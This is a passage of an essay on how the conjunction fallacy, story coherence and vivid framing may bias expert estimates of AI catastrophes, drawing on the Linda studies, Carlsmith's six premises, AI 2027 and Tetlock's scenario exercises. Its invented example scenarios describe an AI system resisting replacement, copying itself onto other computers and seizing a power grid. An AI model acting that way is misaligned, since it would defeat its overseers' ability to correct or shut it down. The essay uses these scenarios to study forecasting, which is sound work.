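Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to settle the matter together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments in which separate groups estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to a category. Hertwig predicted that the slightly odd phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" would remove the effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) preregistered their predictions and repeated the test with 1,032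 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*.

| Experiment | Other categories to judge | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, first | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, second | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, third | Five, ranked before estimating | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
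| Chandrashekar and colleagues | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig's wording removed the effect only in the second experiment, where people had nothing else to judge. It made no difference in the larger replication, where people also had nothing else to judge, so the misreading of "and" looks like a poor explanation for Linda. But Chandrashekar and colleagues also asked about "Republicans and artists" using a second character, James, a rebellious child of artists, and found no conjunction effect with either wording. Whether extra detail raises an estimate depends on the detail and on what people already think of the plain category.

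Kahneman suspected that the second experiment came out as it did because people analyse a category when they see it alone, but compare overall impressions when they see it alongside others. Experts who rank AI catastrophes nearly always see a list. If he was right, a well-drawn scenario's details raise its perceived likelihood most when it appears in a list, though the larger replication found the effect for Linda even without a list.

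The basic finding has held up well when people judge probability rather than frequency. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, includes a version in which each person rated one of the two statements on a six-point scale. "Bank teller" averaged 2.43, and the feminist version averaged 3.38. A second wave gave nearly the same result.

The objection about the word "probable" is harder to dismiss, but it cannot explain all the evidence. Tversky and Kahneman also offered people a bet, in a question that contained neither "probable" nor "and". They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, which would be rolled 20 times, and players could win $25 if the sequence they chose turned up. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, which made it look more typical of a mostly green die. The longer sequence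 can't appear unless the shorter one does, yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer one.

The doctors' answers are also hard to explain as misreading. A doctor who took "partial paralysis" to mean partial paralysis and nothing else could reasonably have judged the pair of symptoms more likely. But when Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of the doctors about this, 60 said they had understood it as one symptom among others. They report no such check on the forecasters in Istanbul, but the question there joined two events, and "and" is less ambiguous between events than between groups of people.

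Other researchers have proposed that people correctly judge something other than probability, such as how strongly Linda's description supports each statement. Trpin and Hartmann, in *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy*, think this approach can be fruitful but argue that existing versions have counter-intuitive consequences in cases nobody has yet tested. The dispute matters less to people who use expert rankings than to psychologists. If experts answer "How well does this fit what I know about AI?" when a survey asks "How probable is this?", they may be rational, but their ranking of the scenarios by probability will still be wrong.

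Motivation and effort help to some extent. Kliegr and colleagues cite a study in which payment for correct answers cut the error rate from 58% to 33%, and another in which neither payment nor feedback worked unless the researchers also simplified the problem. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026), adults who thought aloud made fewer conjunction errors about people's characters, but no fewer when they judged a game of chance with known odds. AI experts presumably take questions about catastrophe seriously, so their error rate may be lower than that of students who answer for course credit, though we can only guess by how much.

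### One path or a family of paths

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has far more detail than anything in these experiments, and much of it runs month by month. It follows a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Chinese spies steal one of its models, the two countries race, and the story splits into two endings. In one, a misaligned AI kills almost everyone, and in the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

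The obvious criticism of such a scenario is false precision. Exact dates suggest knowledge that nobody has, since nobody knows whether a theft would happen at all, let alone in which month. The scenario is also very unlikely to occur exactly as written. Even if it had only twenty details, each 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all of them being right would be 12%.

A defender can reply that the path represents many similar ones. The theft could happen later, another company could be in the lead, or the race could start for another reason, without a theft. If 500 distinct variants ended in takeover and each had a 0.02% chance, their combined chance would be 10%. The low probability of one variant therefore doesn't show that takeover is improbable, just as the poor odds of each lottery ticket don't show that nobody will win.

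The reply is correct about probability. A scenario can show that an outcome is possible, and its probability is a minimum for the whole family of scenarios that lead to that outcome. Tversky and Kahneman accepted both uses, but objected to scenarios as the main tool for estimating a probability, because a string of causally linked, typical events can seem more probable than some of those events alone. The reply works only if readers set aside the one path they followed and estimate the whole family. The forecasters in Istanbul could have treated the invasion of Poland as one of many ways for relations to break down, but the experiment didn't prompt them to. It is reasonable to suspect that the details of *AI 2027* will also influence readers who are asked about takeover, though the Istanbul result doesn't measure how much.

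A specific scenario can also lead people to invest in defending against needlessly narrow risks, as Yudkowsky warns. A government that took the theft in *AI 2027* as a forecast might guard only one kind of company against one kind of spy. Protecting against theft by anyone makes a less vivid story but would cover more of the possible scenarios.

A survey could, in principle, keep added detail from inflating estimates by leaving out the story and asking only about an outcome, such as "AI systems permanently take control from humans by 2050." But a vague question leaves each expert to imagine a different event, and an expert who cannot think of how it would happen may answer too low. Another option is to keep the steps and ask the expert to estimate the probability of each.

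### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, for example, Carlsmith set out six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

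| Premise, if the earlier ones are true | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
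| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

This layout helps readers see where they disagree. Carlsmith gives reasons for each number, and readers can substitute their own numbers. For example, he put the fifth premise at only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the end of human power. Someone who thinks that AI systems capable of that much damage could easily end human power too can write 80% instead, which doubles the total.

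Carlsmith described his figures as unstable. With low and high estimates for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Modest changes to the premises are enough to reach the figure of more than 10% that he gave in May 2022. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value (65% to about 75%, 80% to 92%, and 40% to 46%) increases the product from 5.1% to 10.3%.

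### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls one way this method can go wrong the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone lists many steps that a disaster requires, assigns each a moderate probability, multiplies them, and gets a reassuringly small number. The multiplication is valid, but there are problems with the probabilities that go into it and with the routes to disaster that the list leaves out. Carlsmith discusses three such problems himself.

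When people estimate the chance of a later step, they may fail to imagine what they would believe if the earlier steps had happened. Suppose AI systems are equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If they are hard to control, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if they are easy to control, each has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But if the first step occurs, it is strong evidence that AI is hard to control, so the second step then has an 82% chance. If that occurs too, the third has an 89% chance. The correct product is 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36%, nearly three times the naive answer. These numbers are invented, but the later premises in Carlsmith's argument plausibly depend on each other in this way. If AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, many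 hopeful assumptions would have failed.

The final probability may also depend on how many steps someone divides the argument into. Many people are reluctant to say that anything is more than 95% certain. If they divide a virtually certain claim into ten parts and give each part 95%, the product is about 60%, even though they have learned nothing that would justify the drop.

Finally, a disaster may happen without one of the steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* mentions that people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that the second premise requires. Less capable kinds of systems might also seek power. The product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, given Carlsmith's other numbers. He would add a percentage point or two to cover such cases, and calls this adjustment "especially unprincipled".

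Errors that seem minor at each step become large in the product if they all go in the same direction. The table below shows the effect of shifting all six of Carlsmith's probabilities together.

| Change to every premise | Product |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points lower | 1.6% |
| 5 points lower | 3.0% |
| Carlsmith's figures | 5.1% |
| 5 points higher | 8.4% |
| 10 points higher (the sixth stops at 100%) | 12.7% |

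Few people could say confidently whether the chance of the fourth premise is 55% or 75%. If they lean the same way on every premise, the final probability changes by a factor of eight. Random errors do less harm because some of them cancel, but the multiple-stage fallacy concerns errors that don't.

Carlsmith tried to check for these effects by restating the argument. A version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, also comes to about 5%. Versions that list the chances of avoiding each problem imply about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, which leaves the same 5%. This agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he adjusted the figures to be consistent with each other. He also did not think the exercise removed much of the possible bias. A better test would give the different versions to different people, as Tversky and Kahneman did in Istanbul.

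He also warns against the opposite remedy, which is to use very few premises or guess the conclusion directly, because this can hide how many things have to go wrong. Some outcomes require a long series of events, so getting a small answer by multiplying many numbers doesn't prove a fallacy. To show one, a critic has to identify a conditional probability that is too low or a missing route to the outcome.

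This creates a problem for rankings when researchers break some threats into steps but judge others at a glance. Suppose an expert would give AI takeover 10% at a glance but 5% after multiplying six steps, and would give an AI-aided biological attack 8% at a glance. Takeover ranks first if the expert judges both at a glance, but second if the expert breaks only takeover into steps, even though the expert has learned nothing new about biological weapons. To compare the two fairly, the expert would have to break down the attack as well, including the skills, materials and luck the attackers would need.

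Yudkowsky cites research showing that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 52%, which is higher than most people expect. A disaster that any of many groups could cause, such as an attack with an AI-designed virus, needs only one of them to act. Experts judging at a glance may therefore rate the likelihood of such a disaster too low and that of a takeover with a clear plot too high, though this is an inference from studies of other people and other questions.

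### Does breaking a forecast into parts make it more accurate?

Breaking a scenario into steps and multiplying their probabilities can make a forecast more coherent. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, but 65% of the students gave it the higher figure. The error rate fell to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25% when they estimated numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes.

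Those students were estimating numbers of men in a survey, which are easy to picture. Similar hints reduced the error much less in the Linda problem. Even when Tversky and Kahneman replaced "bank teller" with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so in this respect they resemble the Linda problem more than the heart attack question. Even if hints made experts' estimates more coherent, the estimates would not necessarily be more accurate.

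A method from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, avoids one weakness of Carlsmith's chain. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked people to name events that would change their minds about AI risk, and to say what they would believe if each event did happen and if it did not. The probability of catastrophe then has two parts:

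P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe given event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe given no event).

One event in the study was developers having to disable a power-seeking AI system by 2050, at a cost of more than $5 million. Suppose a forecaster gives this a 30% chance, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it happens and 1% if it doesn't. The total chance of catastrophe is then 3% plus 0.7%, or 3.7%. The tree includes the 0.7% chance of catastrophe without that warning. A chain that treated the event as a necessary step would leave it out and give only 3%.

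The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate forecasts. They defined the catastrophe as AI helping to reduce the world's population below 5,000 before 2100. From the interviews they wrote 75 questions about events that could come before it, and eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts for them. The researchers scored each question by how much learning its answer would, on average, change a forecaster's estimated probability of extinction. This "value of information" is low if an event wouldn't change the estimate, or if it would change it a lot but almost certainly won't happen.

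They compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 questions from the interviews scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant.

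"Informative" here means that the forecasters expected to change their minds. It does not mean that their estimates were accurate, or became more so when they considered the parts. People can misjudge what they would believe after an event just as they can misjudge the event, and these eight gave many of their answers very quickly. The popular questions were also easy to outperform, because the websites had chosen them for general interest, not for their relevance to extinction.

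The method also takes a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews to conduct and dozens of questions to write, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest a shorter version for most uses. The first questions resolve in 2030. McCaslin and colleagues list, as one possible next step, checking from then on whether forecasters who said a given event would change their minds actually do change them.

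## Why does a coherent story seem more probable?

When Tversky and Kahneman added an invasion of Poland to their question in Istanbul, they added a detail and a cause at the same time. The two can be separated. Story coherence is how well the events of a scenario hang together as causes and effects, and it can vary while the amount of detail stays the same. Here are two invented scenarios, each with five events in forty words:

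- **Chain.** A company falls behind its rival, so it skips its safety tests. The untested AI system learns that its operators will replace it. To prevent this, it copies itself onto other computers. The copies then seize a country's power grid.
- **List.** A company falls behind its rival. A second company skips its safety tests. One AI system learns that its operators will replace it. A different system copies itself onto other computers. A third system then seizes a country's power grid.

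Most readers will probably find the chain more believable, and they are right up to a point, because a causal link can make two events several times as likely to occur together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some AI system copies itself onto other computers by 2050, and a 2% chance that some AI system seizes a power grid. If the two events are unrelated, the chance of both is 10% of 2%, or 0.2%. If copying makes a seizure much more likely, so that a seizure follows 15% of the time, the chance of both is 1.5%.

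But the linked pair is still less likely than a seizure by any route, at 2%, and the link doesn't change the 10% chance that the copying happens. Readers are mistaken if they raise their estimate of the first step or the ending because the story flows smoothly, when they have learned nothing new about AI.

### Imagining, explaining and putting events in order

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited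 to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of its record did not differ.

Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined. Their predictions matched those of students who had only imagined it. This counts against the idea that causal connections make a scenario convincing, because students who had worked out the connections should have been more convinced. Carroll proposed that an event seems more likely once it is easier to picture. The students who only imagined a victory may also have thought of some causes without being asked.

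The basic effect appeared in many other experiments. In one that Reynolds describes, by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them.

In a review of such experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed a different mechanism. To explain or imagine something, people temporarily assume that it is true and see how well it accounts for the evidence. This assumption changes what information they look for, leads them to interpret what they find as supporting it, and makes them neglect the alternatives. If Koehler is right, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true will raise their confidence in it. Experts in a survey might therefore give a higher probability for an AI takeover if they had to work out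 how it would happen before estimating its probability, rather than after.

None of these experiments kept the facts the same and changed only how well they connected. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie came closer in *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1988), in which students judged a murder case. In "story order", the evidence followed the order of events. In "witness order", it came one witness at a time, as in most trials, and listeners had to piece the events together. Pennington and Hastie varied the order separately for the prosecution and the defense. The table shows the share of students who found the defendant guilty.

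| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Given the same evidence, 78% of students convicted when only the prosecution's case was arranged as a story, and 31% did when only the defense's was. When both sides used the same order, story or not, about 60% convicted. If experts respond in the same way, a threat model will do best in a survey when it is told as a story and the others read like lists.

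However, the participants were students deciding whether a man was guilty of a past crime, and their verdicts were not probability estimates. Story order may also simply have made the evidence easier to follow and remember.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

In the most relevant test, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts on politics and economics for almost 20 years and published the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book by Collins, the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. Tetlock placed them on a scale of thinking styles from "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, to "foxes", who draw on many small ones, see the case for opposing outcomes and change their minds more readily. Foxes made better forecasts than hedgehogs.

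Their advantage disappeared in one exercise. Scenario consultants claim to cure businesspeople of overconfidence by having them imagine a wide range of futures, with a full story of how each would come about. Tetlock tried the technique on some of his experts, asking them whether Canada would break up and what would happen to the Japanese economy.

The simple version of the Canadian question was whether Quebec would secede. The longer version split the future into branches that combined the separatist party's election results, a referendum's outcome, the state of the economy and the bitterness of the dispute. The branches could be very specific. *Mind Wide Open*, a Bet On It post by the economist Bryan Caplan, quotes one in which Quebec leaves, the isolated Maritime provinces cling to Ontario, and Alberta flirts with the United States.

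On the simple question, the experts' probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. Across the branches they added up to 158% on average, and for foxes to 209%. Only one of the branches could come true, so many of these estimates had to be too high, regardless of what happened to Canada. Tetlock attributed this to the vivid images and plausible plots, and to experts finding it increasingly hard to keep all the other possibilities in mind.

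Exercises of this kind often end with a request to adjust the figures until they total 100%. That would correct the inflation if every estimate had grown in the same proportion. But LeCompte reports, in a chapter-by-chapter summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, that imagining scenarios raised estimates more for those involving change than for those in which things stayed the same.

Suppose an expert initially gives a united Canada an 80% chance and a break-up 20%, but ends the exercise at 85% and 73%. These invented figures total 158%, and scaling them down to total 100% gives 54% and 46%. The estimates are coherent again, but the expert now considers a break-up more than twice as likely as before.

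Foxes had much the same problem. When Tetlock pointed out the contradiction, hedgehogs tended to return to their earlier forecasts, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had given during the exercise. The foxes' accuracy fell to about the hedgehogs' level. The hedgehogs' accuracy did not change, according to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, because they had dismissed any scenario that did not fit their theories.

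Their stubbornness helped them here, but it would also have led them to dismiss a correct warning. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found similar resistance when professional observers of world politics judged the past. Those who had strong theories and liked settled explanations were more likely to reject claims that history had nearly turned out differently.

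Imagining a scenario distorted specialists' probability estimates more than those of experts from other fields, and Caplan says foxes who specialised in the subject were affected most. This may be because specialists know more facts from which to build a convincing plot.

The exercise can't isolate the effect of coherence because it changed the number of options along with the stories. Collins notes that splitting a question into parts often pushes the total above 100%, so the totals don't show how much of the excess was due to coherence. LeCompte reports that more detail increased the excess, which suggests that the content of the branches mattered as well as their number, but a more detailed story isn't necessarily more coherent.

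The evidence on accuracy is also thin, because it comes from only two topics. Caplan stresses that the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Canada's break-up was one such event, but Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by only 50.6% to 49.4%, so an expert who had become more worried about secession was not obviously being unreasonable.

In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) return to their proposal to keep using scenarios but combine them with numerical forecasts. They describe scenario planners as people who think the future has too many possibilities to be judged by anything except plausibility. Experts who rank AI catastrophes by probability have to make their figures add up, which such planners never have to do.

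### Takeover and slow loss of influence as stories

Tetlock's experts judged countries and economies, and it is not known whether stories influence AI experts in the same way. If they do, the effect should be clearest when experts compare an AI takeover with the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

A takeover scenario has a main character, an AI system that pursues a goal, meets human opposition, and at some moment wins. The causes of gradual disempowerment are spread across thousands of companies and many governments, and nobody intends the result. There may be no particular year in which humans lose control, and no single decision that would have prevented it.

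Both accounts have causes and effects, so both are coherent, but the second is harder to keep in mind as a whole. Tešić and Hahn list simplicity among the features that make people more likely to believe an explanation, and one agent with one motive is about as simple as an explanation of a catastrophe can be.

The hypothesis is that experts give takeover a higher probability, relative to gradual disempowerment, than they would if both were presented in an equally story-like form. To test this, researchers could randomly assign experts to read about gradual disempowerment either as an analysis of institutions or as the story of one government minister who watches it happen, with the same events at the same length. If the hypothesis is right, the experts who read the story should give a higher estimate. Equal estimates would be evidence against the hypothesis, and so would a lower estimate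 from the story's readers, which could happen if experts distrust anything that resembles fiction.

The reverse test, which presents the takeover scenario as a list, needs more care because the list must state every causal link in the story. Otherwise experts might lower their estimates because they have less information, as they reasonably should with the list of five events above.

Existing surveys give the hypothesis little support. In the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues, "Superintelligence", which features a single hostile AI system, had about the same median probability as Part 1 of "What failure looks like", which has no takeover. The highest median was for "other scenarios", which had no story. These results count against a very strong effect. A moderate one is still possible, since the survey does not show how respondents would have rated "Superintelligence" if its plot had been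 less tidy. Respondents were also asked for estimates only on scenarios they had already thought about for an hour, which may weaken the influence of a good plot.

The time that experts spend on a scenario could matter more than how it is written. Safety researchers were working through takeover scenarios long before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in 2025. If imagining a catastrophe makes it seem more likely, estimates for the oldest threat models should have risen the most. But most of the 2020 respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since entering the field, so something else must have outweighed any effect of imagining it.

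### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and audience questions for 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's beliefs before and after the event.

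People chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher range the second time and 6 chose a lower one.

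| Familiarity with the topic | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

After an hour of argument at Harvard, estimates rose, mostly among newcomers. In Tetlock's exercise, the specialists' estimates changed most. The two results may be compatible, because Tetlock's specialists were building new scenarios, while the self-described experts at Harvard had presumably heard Soares's case before. But there were only ten of those experts, and two changed their answers, so the difference between the results needs little explanation.

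This is weak evidence about stories. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and gave high estimates from the start. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, though that question did not include the assumption about unimpeded companies. About 180 people attended, so half of them are missing from the comparison. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report a higher risk after the talk, even anonymously. No comparison group heard the same arguments in a less story-like form, and nobody ranked takeover against other threats.

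A change of mind after hearing an argument isn't a bias either, since people who had never heard the case for AI risk may have learned something. Kestin and Soares point out that people whose estimates changed also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that these people had really updated their beliefs. But Koehler's account predicts that people become more confident after treating a possibility as true, whether or not they have learned anything, so the rise in confidence fits both explanations.

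### When coherence is evidence

Detectives and historians rightly trust an account more when separate pieces of evidence fit together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI company has hidden a failed safety test, and then an employee says it has. Employees like this one would say so 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so the report triples the odds from 1:19 to 3:19, raising the probability to 14%. If three employees say the same thing and none has influenced the others, the odds triple three times, to 27:19, and the probability rises to 59%.

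This works only if the sources are independent and at least partly reliable. Sources are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, one source's report doesn't help us predict what the others will say. If all three employees were repeating the same colleague's rumour, their reports would count as only one, and the probability would stay at 14%. If employees were as likely to make the accusation when it was false as when it was true, the probability would stay at 5% however many of them made it.

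Even if the sources are independent and partly reliable and everything else is equal, no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of reports is the more probable one. The philosophers Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), and Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), proved versions of this result. In some cases, which set is more probable depends on how reliable the sources are.

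A scenario by one author does not meet the first condition, because its events are not reports from separate sources. The same person chose them all and left out whatever did not fit. A skilled author could write an equally coherent scenario whether or not the world was heading that way, much as the employee would make the accusation in either case. Extra authors help only if they work separately. *AI 2027* has five authors, but they wrote a single account together. Experts who have read the same books, or each other's reasons in a Delphi study, are not fully independent either.

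Adding a detail can make a scenario more coherent but less probable. Suppose an AI system in a story has to seize a power grid that is not connected to the internet. The author can explain how it does this by adding an engineer who secretly works for the system. The plot now makes sense, but it also requires that such an engineer exist.

Independent evidence can still support the parts of a scenario. People who were not involved in writing *AI 2027* have tested AI systems for deception in laboratories and recorded thefts from technology companies. For gradual disempowerment, there is evidence on wages and on how governments that depend on oil revenue treat their citizens. If such sources are partly reliable and point to the same conclusion, their agreement is some evidence for it, and an expert can weigh that evidence for both threats without reading a story about either.

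Failure to write a coherent scenario can be evidence too. If capable people had tried for years to describe how humans could permanently lose their influence without a takeover, and every attempt had a gap that nobody could fill, experts would have a reason to lower their estimates. A coherent scenario removes that reason, but its coherence has no bearing on how likely its first steps are.

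## Are vivid catastrophes overrated?

A scenario can also seem probable because its description is vivid, meaning concrete, emotional and easy to picture, whether or not its events connect well. The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind.

Availability does not require vividness. Yudkowsky cites the question of whether more English words have R as their first letter or their third. Most people wrongly say the first because "rope" is easier to recall than "park", a difference that has nothing to do with vividness. Vividness can also affect judgment without availability. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, describe an experiment in which photographs made arguments easier to recall and changed people's judgments, but the change in judgment did not depend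 on recall.

For AI researchers, vividness and ease of recall may favour different scenarios. They probably see people trust a chatbot's wrong answer every week, so dull examples of overreliance come to mind easily. A machine seizing a power grid is far more vivid, but the only examples they can recall are fictional.

### Tornadoes and asthma

The best-known evidence that people overrate dramatic dangers comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). The researchers showed 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation whose members they considered especially well informed. For each pair, people chose the cause that killed more Americans and estimated how many times more deaths it caused.

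| Cause with more deaths | Compared with | Times as many deaths | Students who were right | League members who were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Homicide | 1.3 | 32% | 30% |
| Stroke | All accidents | 1.85 | 20% | 23% |
| Asthma | Tornadoes | 21 | 42% | 68% |
| Lightning | Botulism | 52 | 37% | 45% |

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage distorted people's estimates of how often different causes kill. In 184 days of a local newspaper, they counted 36 deaths from tornadoes and 49 from heart disease, which kills about 8,000 times as many people as tornadoes do. The newspaper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides and mentioned no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. In a further experiment, the researchers told people about the likely sources of error and asked them to avoid these errors, but they could not correct their answers.

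Despite these results, people had the broad order of the causes right. The causes ranged from about one death a year to 1.7 million. When other students estimated the number of deaths from each, their average estimates correlated at about 0.9 with the true figures on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect match. People could generally pick the deadlier of two causes if it killed at least twice as many people, but they often failed when the figures were closer.

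That result is discouraging for rankings of AI catastrophes. In the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues, the highest median for a named scenario was only 1.25 times the lowest. If the true probabilities are that close, ranking them requires the kind of comparison that people often got wrong about causes of death, even after reading about those causes in the news.

Later evidence has also counted against the claim about drama. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalyzed the original estimates, from 74 people, and data from two later studies of the same causes of death, with 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. He sorted the causes into dramatic ones, such as floods and homicide, and undramatic ones, such as diabetes, and compared each cause's true rank with its rank in media coverage and in people's estimates.

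The media ranked dramatic causes of death too high in all three countries, but people did so only in the American study. Across the three studies, the data were about seven times as likely if drama made no difference to people's errors as if it did. The number of deaths from a cause that people could recall among those they knew predicted their estimates in all three countries. Pachur concludes that people can discount examples from the media when they have better ones.

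Pachur's method would miss distortions too small to change a rank, and the two later samples were small. He also points out that the media might still affect how much people worry about a danger, even if they don't affect people's estimates of its death toll. So his results are more reassuring for rankings by probability than for rankings by concern.

These studies may not be very reassuring about AI catastrophes in either case. Participants could draw on deaths among people they knew, but experts have no such examples of an AI takeover. They might instead rely on films, news stories, or what their colleagues fear. This is a guess, since Pachur studied only causes of death that already occur.

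### When a danger is hard to imagine

If people judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can picture it, asking them to picture one that is hard to imagine should make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, reprinted from a 1985 article), using an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read that it caused familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles. Others read about hard-to-picture symptoms, such as an inflamed liver.

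Compared with students who had only read about the same symptoms, those who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who tried to imagine the obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. The students apparently took the difficulty of imagining the symptoms as evidence that they wouldn't catch the disease, though it had no bearing on their actual risk.

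Most experiments on imagination use events that are easy to picture, such as a candidate winning an election, so they would not have shown that difficulty picturing an event can make it seem less likely. Experts who try to imagine gradual disempowerment and come up with nothing definite may conclude that it is unlikely. The same exercise could raise their estimate for a biological attack, because they can easily picture a laboratory and a hospital. But Sherman and colleagues asked students about their own health, and it is unclear how well the result applies to experts who have spent years studying a threat.

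### Does vivid presentation persuade people?

Other researchers kept the message the same and varied how vividly they presented it, for example by adding photographs or replacing statistics with one person's story. In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed these studies and judged the effect of vividness "weak if existent at all". Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, agreed that vividness often has no effect on attitudes, but noted that it sometimes makes a message more persuasive and sometimes less. They proposed that a vivid message brings more thoughts to mind, and that its effect depends on whether those thoughts are favourable.

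Thirty years later, Blondé and Girandola found more positive results overall when they combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, most of them students. On average, vivid messages moved attitudes in the intended direction by 0.31 standard deviations, and intentions to act by 0.39. The attitude figure means that the average person who saw a vivid message had a more favourable attitude than about 62% of those who saw a dull one.

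These averages are probably too high. Without the most extreme results, they fall to 0.17 and 0.22. Blondé and Girandola also left out experiments that reported a non-significant result but not the figures needed to calculate its size, so the averages probably under-represent failures. The results varied widely. In one experiment, people who heard a concretely worded editorial agreed with it less than those who heard an abstract version. Vividness also changed attitudes less when the topic was negative, as AI catastrophe is.

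None of these averages measures how likely people think an outcome is. Someone may feel more strongly about smoking after seeing a photograph of a diseased lung without changing their estimate of how many smokers fall ill. So the evidence supports a small effect of vivid presentation on attitudes, and some of it suggests that a danger seems more likely when it is easy to imagine.

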